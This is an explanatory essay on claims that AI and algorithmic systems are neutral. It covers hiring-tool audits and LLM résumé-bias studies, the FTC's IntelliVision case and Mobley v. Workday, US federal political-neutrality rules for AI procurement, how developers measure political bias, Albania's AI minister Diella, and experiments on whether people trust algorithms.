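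A tool can pass the four-fifths rule and still discriminate. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to more than 100 big companies. They assigned the names at random, so only the names could explain a gap in reply rates. Applicants with distinctively Black names heard back 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names. About a quarter of all applications got a reply, so the ratio of the two groups' reply rates was roughly 0.9, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

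Combining results from different jobs can hide a much larger gap. For example, a seller might audit its tool across two jobs, one with many more openings than the other.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job with many openings | 60 of 100 (60%) | 108 of 300 (36%) | 0.60 |
| Job with few openings | 60 of 300 (20%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs together | 120 of 400 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 1.00 |

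The tool fails badly for each job but gets a perfect overall score, because most of the Black applicants applied for the job that was easier to get. Matthew Sellers mentions Stanford research which also found that a hiring tool can pass an audit overall while systematically screening out Black applicants.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has proposed rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. The law firm Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* points out that employees could still sue over unequal effects and use statistics to prove them. Employees are in a stronger legal position than borrowers because Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act.

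### Does the score predict good work?

An employer could pass the four-fifths test by choosing people at random, because the test compares the share of each group selected and doesn't measure whether those people can do the job. A tool could therefore pass even if it predicts job performance well for one group and not at all for another.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
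| Would do the job well | 40 | 40 |
| Selected | 40 | 40 |
| Selected and would do the job well | 32 | 16 |
| Rejected but would have done it well | 8 | 24 |

The ratio is 1.00, but in group B the tool does no better than a lottery and rejects three times as many capable people as in group A. The employer would later find that 60% of its recruits from group B were struggling, compared with 20% from group A, and might blame the recruits.

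Manish Raghavan, Solon Barocas and colleagues looked for evidence on both points in what 18 sellers of hiring assessments had disclosed, and reported the results in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2020). Many sellers promised to reduce bias, but few explained in detail how they built or validated their models. Those that described a method generally aimed for similar selection rates across groups. A designer would build a model, compare the groups' selection rates, remove the inputs that contributed most to any gap, and build it again. A tool built this way can pass the four-fifths test without anyone checking whether it predicts equally well for each group. The survey records only what companies had published at the time, and some may have done more testing than they disclosed.

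Validation is also hard because employers, like lenders, see results only for the people they accept, and performance ratings come from managers who may have biases of their own. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tried to account for the missing results in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), using a large company's records of applications for professional jobs. A conventional model that learned from past decisions chose applicants who were more likely to be worth hiring than those the company's screeners had picked, but it chose far fewer Black and Hispanic people. The researchers then built a model that gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were uncertain, so that the company could learn about them. This model chose stronger and more diverse applicants than the screeners had. The study is some of the best evidence that software can do better than recruiters, and the improvement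 came from changing what the model was rewarded for rather than from hiding race.

### Audits of language models

Many employers now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read applications. Researchers usually test these models for bias by submitting identical résumés under different names. Because only the name changes, any consistent difference in the scores must come from the name. The method can't detect bias that works through proxies, such as the college someone attended, because these are the same in both versions of the résumé.

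In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men and Black men lower than equally qualified white men. If employers used a cut-off score for hiring, these differences would change a candidate's chances by about one to three percentage points. That is about as large as the racial gap Kline and his co-authors found among human employers, although the two studies measured different things.

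In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado had 22 models choose between matched male and female candidates for jobs in 70 occupations. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, so men's selection rate was 0.76 of women's, which fails the four-fifths test. However, a forced choice between equals exaggerates small preferences because nothing else can decide the result. The models also chose the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5% of the time, so they fail the test of like treatment too. An employer could reduce this order effect by running each comparison in both orders.

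An earlier study, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), found the opposite pattern. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested models that rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of tests and women's names in only 11.1%. The direction of the bias depends on the model and the task, so "AI favours women" and "AI favours white men" are both poor summaries, and an audit of one model or task is weak evidence about another.

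Whether a fix for bias works also depends on details that a seller's demonstration might omit. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings* (2025), found that telling a model not to discriminate worked in a bare test. When they added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. Adjusting the model's internal representation of race and gender reduced the gaps to below 2.5%. Buyers should therefore ask for a test that uses their own instructions and job adverts.

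In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), Eitan Anzenberg and colleagues at Eightfold, a hiring software company, compared the company's product with general-purpose language models. On about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, the product's lowest ratio for any racial group was 0.957, compared with 0.809 for the best general-purpose model. When the researchers combined race and gender, the figures were 0.906 and 0.773. The product was also more accurate. These claims are much more useful than "unbiased", because another team could try to reproduce them. But Eightfold had an interest in the result, and it chose the data and the instructions given to the other models.

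A randomised trial compares AI with people more directly, though only for interviewing. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel assigned 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer service jobs, to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days, and applicants reported gender discrimination about half as often. Few sellers provide even retention data, which is a crude measure of how well people do the job.

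### When "zero bias" is false advertising

American consumer law bans advertising that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. Companies must also have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. The FTC can therefore act against a seller that called its product unbiased without good evidence, even if the agency hasn't proved that the product is biased.

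The agency used this rule against IntelliVision in December 2024. The company had submitted its software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, whose published test results showed that error rates differed by sex and by region of birth. By one measure, the company's algorithms were not among the 100 best that NIST had tested, although it told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. The "millions of faces" were images of about 100,000 people, plus variants the company had generated from those images. Such variants may help software handle poor lighting, but they add no information about people who weren't in the original set.

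All five commissioners voted for the case, but Andrew Ferguson, a Republican, wrote separately about the meaning of "bias". In his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he said that unequal error rates are "not necessarily the only or best definition". Others might consider the designer's intentions, or whether a gap reflects a real difference between groups. But IntelliVision had not said which meaning it intended, so it needed evidence for every reasonable one.

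This puts the burden of a vague claim on the seller, which seems right. A company that advertises "a ratio above 0.80 for women in these six jobs" has to support only that figure, but advertising "zero bias" in a tool like COMPAS may promise something impossible, because common fairness measures conflict when base rates differ between groups. Face recognition is easier to test because there is a correct answer to whether two photographs show the same person.

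The settlement bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias without what the FTC called "competent and reliable testing", and each violation could cost the company up to $51,744. The order became final in January 2025; Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) dates the announcement to the 14th. The order gives nothing to people the software failed to recognise, and a seller can avoid this kind of case by making no claims about accuracy or bias.

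Ferguson has since become the FTC's chairman. The agency still pursues false claims about AI products. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over an "Active Listening" marketing service, though that case was not about bias. Its main new initiative is a policy statement proposed on 1 July 2026, in which it said that a company may be deceiving customers if it deliberately distorts its system's outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims. The proposal carries out an order from President Trump, and the agency took comments until 31 July.

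The new proposal also holds companies to what their advertising leads customers to expect, but it could push sellers the other way. According to the text reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), steering a system may be deceptive even if a company does it to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI Act, though truthful disclosure may avoid the problem. A seller that adjusts its scores to narrow a racial gap would therefore be wise to say so. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the policy would violate the First Amendment by having the government judge which AI outputs are accurate enough (EFF, 2026).

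### Mobley v. Workday

Rejected applicants aren't the seller's customers, so they need a different kind of law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was turned down every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

Title VII covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, but let the claims about unequal effects continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Lin reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so Lin did not decide whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Under her ruling,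 a seller can be liable if employers delegate screening to it, but other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

The EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI hiring tools in January 2025, but Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the agency theory doesn't depend on it. Congress didn't define "agent", so courts give the word its ordinary legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf and under their control. Control is hard to establish because an employer usually can't inspect a seller's scoring rules. Chang answers that the employer keeps the right to switch off features, override results or end the contract, and that a right of control counts even if nobody uses it. On this view, a company that scores applications could be an agent, but one that only stores them would not be.

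The lawsuit has grown since then. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective claim under the federal age discrimination law, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 Lin ruled that Workday could also face claims under California law from applicants in other states, and let the claim about employment gaps and disability proceed. Reports of the case often cite 1.1 billion applications. Chang says Workday's software processed them, while Matthew Sellers says they were rejected using it. Neither description establishes how many an AI feature scored.

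On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective and refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenged". Workday said that each employer turns on and configures the features, and that there is no evidence the features scored most of the people who joined the collective. This defence is strong against a group claim because applicants' experiences may differ between employers. It is less helpful on whether Workday acted as the employers' agent, because the more control employers have over the software, the easier it is to meet the control part of the legal definition of agency.

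Workday also pointed out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison is weak because people who join a lawsuit over rejection will mostly report being rejected. A better one would compare older and younger applicants' success rates at both sets of employers. But Workday says the data it handed over don't include age, so the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age. If those are the only records Workday has, it can't have used them to check whether its tools harm older applicants. It may have tested the tools on other data, and publishing those results would help its case with buyers and the public.

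Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, applicants can still sue individually, but few could afford the statistical work needed to prove unequal effects.

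## Can an AI system be politically neutral, and who decides?

Since December 2025, US federal agencies have had to make political neutrality a term of most new contracts for large language models. Companies that sell these models to the government therefore have less choice about claiming neutrality than a company deciding whether to advertise its hiring software as unbiased.

### From executive order to contract clause

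President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump as saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". The order itself, reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), tells agencies to buy only models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles":

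- **Truth-seeking.** The model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Its developer may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

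The exception at the end is large, because a developer can be open about a model's judgements by disclosing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any user's question. This part of the order therefore works more like a labelling rule than a ban on bias.

The order's best evidence is a real failure by Google's Gemini, which the order doesn't name. In February 2024, Gemini changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. Google explained that it had tuned the tool to show a range of people and had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. A government archive or a school could not use such a tool for history.

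The two principles can also conflict. The order's definition of DEI covers both the suppression of facts about race or sex and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If an official asks a model whether large American employers discriminate by race, a truthful answer would mention the experiment in Kline, Rose and Walters's paper, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. An official who reads the second principle broadly could call that answer dogma.

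On 11 December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued guidance titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The guidance leaves out the words "such as DEI" and mainly requires sellers to provide documents. Every seller must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for system prompts, details of content filters and the results of the seller's own bias tests.

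The guidance sets no pass mark, and the minimum documentation it requires need not include a test of political bias. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance does not rule out any particular model. Hickok (2026) objects that it lets sellers evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

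Agencies then wrote this into contracts in different ways. The clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) goes further than the order, which forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements. Under the clause, a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, regardless of intent. No model could obey this literally, because the clause also requires accuracy, and a model that accurately tells a user that vaccines don't cause autism disfavours a viewpoint.

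The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for the whole government, revised its AI contract clause twice. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), named DEI as a dogma and let the government test models with benchmarks it could keep secret. It also barred models from refusing government requests because of their makers' discretionary policies. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the June draft dropped this last rule but made the neutrality duty stricter. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause removed most of the neutrality wording.

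| Document | The seller's duty | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|
| Budget office guidance, December 2025 | Accept the two principles and supply documents | Mainly the seller |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Make "commercial efforts" to be neutral | The government, with tests it can keep secret |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Favour no party, ideology or viewpoint by default | The seller, on tests the government approves |
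| GSA draft, June 2026 | Ensure neutrality | The government, which must reveal its tests if it penalises a seller for bias |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective | The government, which may look for "unsolicited ideological content" |

The final GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA planned to add it to its main purchasing schedule in November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. By contrast, the Pentagon sent its buyers templates on 20 October for writing both principles into contracts. Buyers can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company could therefore sell the same model to two parts of the government under different definitions of neutrality.

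### A buyer's specification or a political test?

Supporters can say that the government is only specifying what it wants to buy. The order says that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI models, and it directs the budget office to let developers comply in different ways. Officials who use a model to summarise evidence or answer the public have good reason to want one whose answers aren't slanted by its maker's politics.

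Critics mostly object to the vagueness of the standard and to who applies it. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of GSA's June draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the final wording with "Hallelujah" and said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The same article quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means and worries that officials could use the phrase to reject a company over content they dislike.

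That worry has some basis, since officials in the humanities grants case asked ChatGPT about DEI without defining it, then cancelled awards. An official who wants to punish a company needs only a vague term and a test the company can't see. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final GSA clause leaves some opportunity for this, but less than the drafts did. Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* asks what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" would mean in practice, since it surely can't mean that algorithms must favour discrimination.

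The strongest objection, though, is that the order names only one side's ideas as an example of dogma. If it said "nationalism" instead of "DEI" but otherwise stayed the same, its supporters would immediately see that it was partisan. The budget office therefore made an improvement by dropping the example, although it remains in the order.

### When correcting bias counts as bias

The same disagreement affects software that companies use on the public. In 2024, Colorado passed a law that places duties on developers to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination (PYMNTS, *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation*, 2026). In a second order, in December 2025, Trump told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC responded in July 2026 with its proposed policy on deceptive steering,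 which said that Colorado's law appeared to coerce companies into changing outputs to serve the state's ideological objectives.

Colorado defends correcting AI systems as neutrality between groups, while the FTC defends leaving their outputs alone as neutrality between ideologies. An example shows why both can sound right. Suppose 90% of a country's company directors are men, but an image generator draws directors as men 98% of the time because of the photographs it learned from. Its developer could leave the figure at 98%, which reflects the training data, reduce it to 90%, which reflects the country, or reduce it to 50%, which treats the sexes alike. Reducing it to 90% corrects an error, whereas reducing it to 50% replaces a description with an ideal, which may be fine for a careers leaflet but misleading in a report on who runs companies.

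Calling an output "truthful" is therefore useful only when someone has specified what it is supposed to be true of. In the hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues, predicting illness instead of spending narrowed the racial gap without falsifying anything. The FTC's concern makes more sense if a hiring tool already predicts performance equally well for every group and its developer then raises one group's scores. Employers would then get less accurate information, and they ought to know that.

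Disclosure might settle some of these cases, provided companies make it clearly, conspicuously and repeatedly, as Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains. Without such disclosure, the FTC assumes that users expect truth and accuracy.

The legal argument is weaker than the policy one. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, replies that a company doesn't deceive anyone by obeying a state law that protects consumers. The EFF argues that the FTC can't override state AI laws that Congress has left in place, and that the policy is vague enough to let officials put informal pressure on developers. Both groups oppose the policy, but they are right that the FTC's power over deception comes from a statute that doesn't mention AI or state discrimination law.

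Colorado had already replaced the law when the FTC used it as its example. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) dates the repeal to 14 May, seven weeks earlier. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended after Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier law, and that the state's attorney general scheduled a 26 October hearing on detailed rules.

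The federal purchasing rules also put some pressure on developers. Vought's guidance lets agencies ask sellers about any change made to comply with the rules of "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government", which includes state governments. A developer that changes a model to comply with Colorado's rules may have to explain the change to a federal buyer.

### How to measure political bias

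Early studies often gave language models political questionnaires. Paul Röttger and colleagues, in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), found that models' answers to one popular questionnaire changed when they could reply in their own words instead of picking an option. Few people ask a chatbot to tick boxes, so developers now use requests that are closer to real ones. The usual test has five steps:

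1. The tester chooses political topics, such as the minimum wage.
2. For each topic, the tester writes matching requests from opposite sides, such as "Write an essay arguing for a higher minimum wage" and the same request with "against".
3. The model answers each request in a separate conversation, so that one answer can't influence the other.
4. A grader, who may be a person or another model, compares the answers for length, quality and willingness to help, and records refusals.
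5. The tester combines the grades into a score.

Combining results into a single figure can hide uneven treatment. Suppose a model refuses 4 of 100 requests from the left and 12 of the 100 matching requests from the right. Its overall refusal rate is only 8%, but it refuses the right three times as often. Similarly, if the left gets the better essay in 20 of 100 pairs and the right in another 20, the average lean is zero even though the model was uneven in 40% of pairs.

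In autumn 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published their methods for measuring political bias within weeks of each other, OpenAI in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* and Anthropic in *Measuring political bias in Claude*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | About 500 prompts on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics |
| Design | Five versions of each question, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | Matching requests from the left and the right |
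| What counts as bias | Dismissing or inflaming the user's view, giving the model's own opinion, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusal | Uneven help, ignoring opposing arguments, refusal |
| Who chose the topics | The company | The company |
| Main grader | An OpenAI model | An Anthropic model, checked against another of its own and one of OpenAI's |

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. The second figure makes bias look rarer than it is in political answers, because it is a share of all answers and most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones.

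In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, two of its own models scored 94% and 95%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The companies have since replaced these models. The test is unlikely to have been crudely rigged, since two rivals scored higher than Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic released the prompts and grading instructions so that others could rerun it. But Anthropic's staff chose which disputes to include, mostly American ones, and decided what counts as a fair answer.

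Grading with a model is cheap and consistent. In Anthropic's checks, its grader and OpenAI's agreed on 92% of cases, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But agreement doesn't prove the graders are right, because models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

Asking the public avoids that problem. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left on most of the questions. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant. The study is the best evidence for the order's premise that the models had a political lean, but it measures perception, and an accurate answer can look slanted to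 someone who is wrong about the facts.

Paired prompts have a similar weakness, because someone must first decide which questions are open, and the two sides often disagree about that. Asking a model to argue that taxes should rise, and then that they should fall, is a fair test. The same method fails for the claim that the 2020 election was stolen, because a model that argues for and against it equally well misleads the users who ask for the case in favor.

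### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes judging an AI system's answer on a controversial issue by "maximum equal approval". People on both sides should approve of the answer equally, and as much as possible.

| Answer | Approval on side A | Approval on side B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
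| 3 | 90% | 65% | 77.5% |

If only the first two answers are available, Stray's standard selects answer 1, although answer 2 has the higher average, and so protects side B from being outvoted. Training a chatbot on users' ratings would push it towards answer 2, especially if side A has more users. With 70% of users on side A, answer 2 would please 78% of all users and answer 1 only 60%.

Both sides like answer 3 better than answer 1, but a strict requirement of equal approval rules it out because side A likes it much more than side B does. A developer could instead look at each answer's approval on the side that likes it less, and pick the answer for which that figure is highest. Answer 1 still ranks above answer 2 under this rule, by 60% to 50%, but answer 3 ranks above both. This rule seems better, because nobody gains from giving both sides an answer they like less.

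Stray's approach has an advantage over a company's own rubric, because the people the model might treat unfairly do the grading. But someone still has to define the sides. Many disputes have more than two, and a small group that belongs to neither party could find every approved answer insulting. Both sides may also approve of a flattering falsehood, so a developer would have to check the facts first.

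### Approximating neutrality

Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no system can be fully neutral, because people disagree about what neutrality is and bias enters through the training data, the algorithm's design and the way people use the system. Phillips-Brown reached a similar conclusion from the gaps that most aims leave open. But Fisher and her co-authors, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, hold that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they describe eight ways to get closer to it.

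Four approaches to political neutrality concern single answers, in which a model can refuse, avoid taking a position, present several reasonable views, or disclose the bias in what it has written. Three concern the whole system, which can treat all political requests the same way, reflect the user's outlook, or be open about its leanings. The last approach is to have many models with different leanings, so that none dominates.

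Each approach has a drawback. A model that refuses every political question is even-handed but useless to a voter trying to understand a ballot measure. One that always presents several views may make a fringe theory look respectable, and one that reflects its users' politics will rarely produce anything they don't want to hear. A market of varied models helps only people who use more than one.

The argument that neutrality is impossible holds against a promise like the Energy Department's, which covers every viewpoint. Some models can still be more biased than others, and the gap between Llama 4's 66% in Anthropic's test and the other models' scores was real. A seller can also support a claim such as "our model refused left-wing and right-wing requests equally often on these 150 topics", and a critic can check it. The US order's disclosure exception is in effect one of the eight techniques,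 and is probably the most practical part of the order.

### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and said that it would make government tenders completely free of corruption. The promise was attractive because Albania has a long history of tender scandals and hopes to join the European Union, and because software has no relatives to favour and no use for a bribe.

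Diella had started that January as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helped people find services and obtain official documents. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft. Rama said that decisions on tenders would pass from ministries to Diella step by step, but the government did not explain at the launch who would oversee it or how they would stop anyone from manipulating it.

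Diella's title was mostly for show. The presidential decree on the new government made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he kept the legal power. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional and protested when Diella's avatar addressed parliament by video.

Even a system that nobody could bribe would need instructions. Suppose two companies bid for a road contract. Company X scores 90 for price and 60 for quality, and company Y scores 65 for price and 90 for quality.

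| Weights | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Price 60%, quality 40% | 78 | 75 |
| Price 40%, quality 60% | 72 | 80 |

An official who knows roughly what each company will offer can choose the winner by setting the weights, even if the software applies them impartially. The official could also write a specification that only one company can meet, or split the contract to avoid a tender. Software could still help by flagging suspicious patterns, such as the same few companies taking turns to win, particularly if it published its findings.

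In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors accused AKSHI's director and deputy director of rigging tenders, and a court placed both under house arrest. The two officials had been running the agency that built and maintained Diella, the supposedly incorruptible minister. They had not been convicted, and the accusations concerned the agency's own contracts, not decisions by Diella.

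## Do people accept a decision more readily when a machine makes it?

Edi Rama's promise that Diella would end corruption could win support only if Albanians trusted software more than the officials it was meant to replace. Researchers have run many experiments on whether people trust machines more than other people, and some on whether using a machine protects people from blame. A neutrality claim could help an institution through either effect. Claimants might accept a refusal more calmly from a benefits office's computer than from its staff, or they might be just as angry but not know whom to blame.

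### Trust before and after a visible mistake

In one experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the correct answer. One group read that this was the average estimate of people in an earlier study. The other read that an algorithm had calculated it from such people's estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only took the average.

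The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

On average, people moved their guesses 30% of the way towards advice from other people and 45% of the way towards advice from an algorithm. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move to 149 in the first case and 152 in the second. The gap was 0.42 standard deviations, a small to medium effect by psychologists' usual standards. The results were similar when 215 people forecast the chart positions of songs (37% for an algorithm, 21% for people) and when 286 predicted how much someone would like a potential date (38% and 26%). The team also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the dating result, and on average they expected people to prefer human advice.

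These experiments are good evidence that the word "algorithm" by itself makes people somewhat more willing to accept advice. But the advice was about a forecast or an estimate, and nobody's job or loan depended on it. The effect was also weaker when participants had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

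Earlier research seemed to find the opposite. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts next to the true results in a practice round. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

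People who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it, because they had seen it make mistakes. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had skipped the practice round and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own mistakes did not clearly lower people's confidence in themselves. Yet the model's forecasts were better and would have earned them an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own. In three of the four studies that tested this, even people who had seen the model outperform the human were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

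Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than the human. The two sets of results are therefore fairly consistent, since people tend to trust an algorithm until they see it make a mistake. If that holds outside the laboratory, trust should last longest where mistakes are hardest to see. Applicants refused a loan never find out whether the lender's score was wrong about them, but pupils in England in 2020 could immediately compare their calculated grade with the one they had expected.

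### Do automated decisions seem fairer?

In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Lee (2018) asked directly about fairness, which is distinct from accuracy. In this online experiment, 228 Americans read about a workplace decision made by either a manager or an algorithm. Of the four decisions studied, assigning tasks and scheduling shifts seemed to need mechanical skills, while hiring and evaluating staff seemed to need human judgement.

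Lee expected algorithms to have an advantage in hiring and evaluation because a manager has more room for bias in these tasks, while an algorithm follows the same procedure every time. Software sellers make much the same argument. But the participants considered an algorithm's decisions in these tasks less fair and less trustworthy than a manager's, because they thought an algorithm lacked intuition and couldn't make subjective judgements. Some found being evaluated by a machine dehumanising.

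For the mechanical tasks, people rated both kinds of decision as equally fair, citing the manager's authority and the algorithm's efficiency and objectivity. Thus, although people associated the algorithm with objectivity, they did not rate its decisions as fairer than the manager's. The study could have missed a modest difference, because only about 28 people read each of the eight combinations of task and decision-maker.

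Knowing how well a machine performs can change whether people prefer it to a human. An influential paper by Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge concluded that patients prefer a human medical provider to an artificial one. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed its data and found that patients preferred the human only when both providers had equally good records. When patients knew that the machine performed better, they clearly preferred it. A hospital may therefore persuade more patients by showing them its software's results than by assuring them in general terms that the software is impartial.

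People also disagree about whether AI is neutral. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) reports how 488 Germans responded to a story in which a landlord and a tenant each get legal advice from an AI tool, and another AI tool then settles their dispute without a judge. One respondent praised the "incorruptibility" of such a system. Another thought AI was "easily manipulated" because it often adopts the user's opinion. A third welcomed its neutral position but worried that people would feed it false information. Most respondents saw more neutral decisions as a secondary benefit, behind savings of time and money.

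In one survey, people who believed that AI gives fair, unbiased and trustworthy recommendations were more willing to accept it in legal disputes. Each extra point of perceived fairness, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 0.3 points more acceptance. Claims that AI is neutral might therefore increase acceptance if people believe them. But respondents were surveyed only once, and those who simply like AI may have answered both questions favourably.

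### People who distrust the human alternative

In the German survey, respondents who thought the country's legal system unfair were no keener on AI than anyone else. Porter's thesis that distrusted officials turn to numbers suggests they would be, because a machine should appeal most to people who expect officials to treat them unfairly. The margin of error leaves room for only a small effect, with acceptance of AI rising by at most about 0.05 points for each point lower that respondents rated the legal system. However, the survey sampled the general public and did not focus on groups that courts have historically treated badly.

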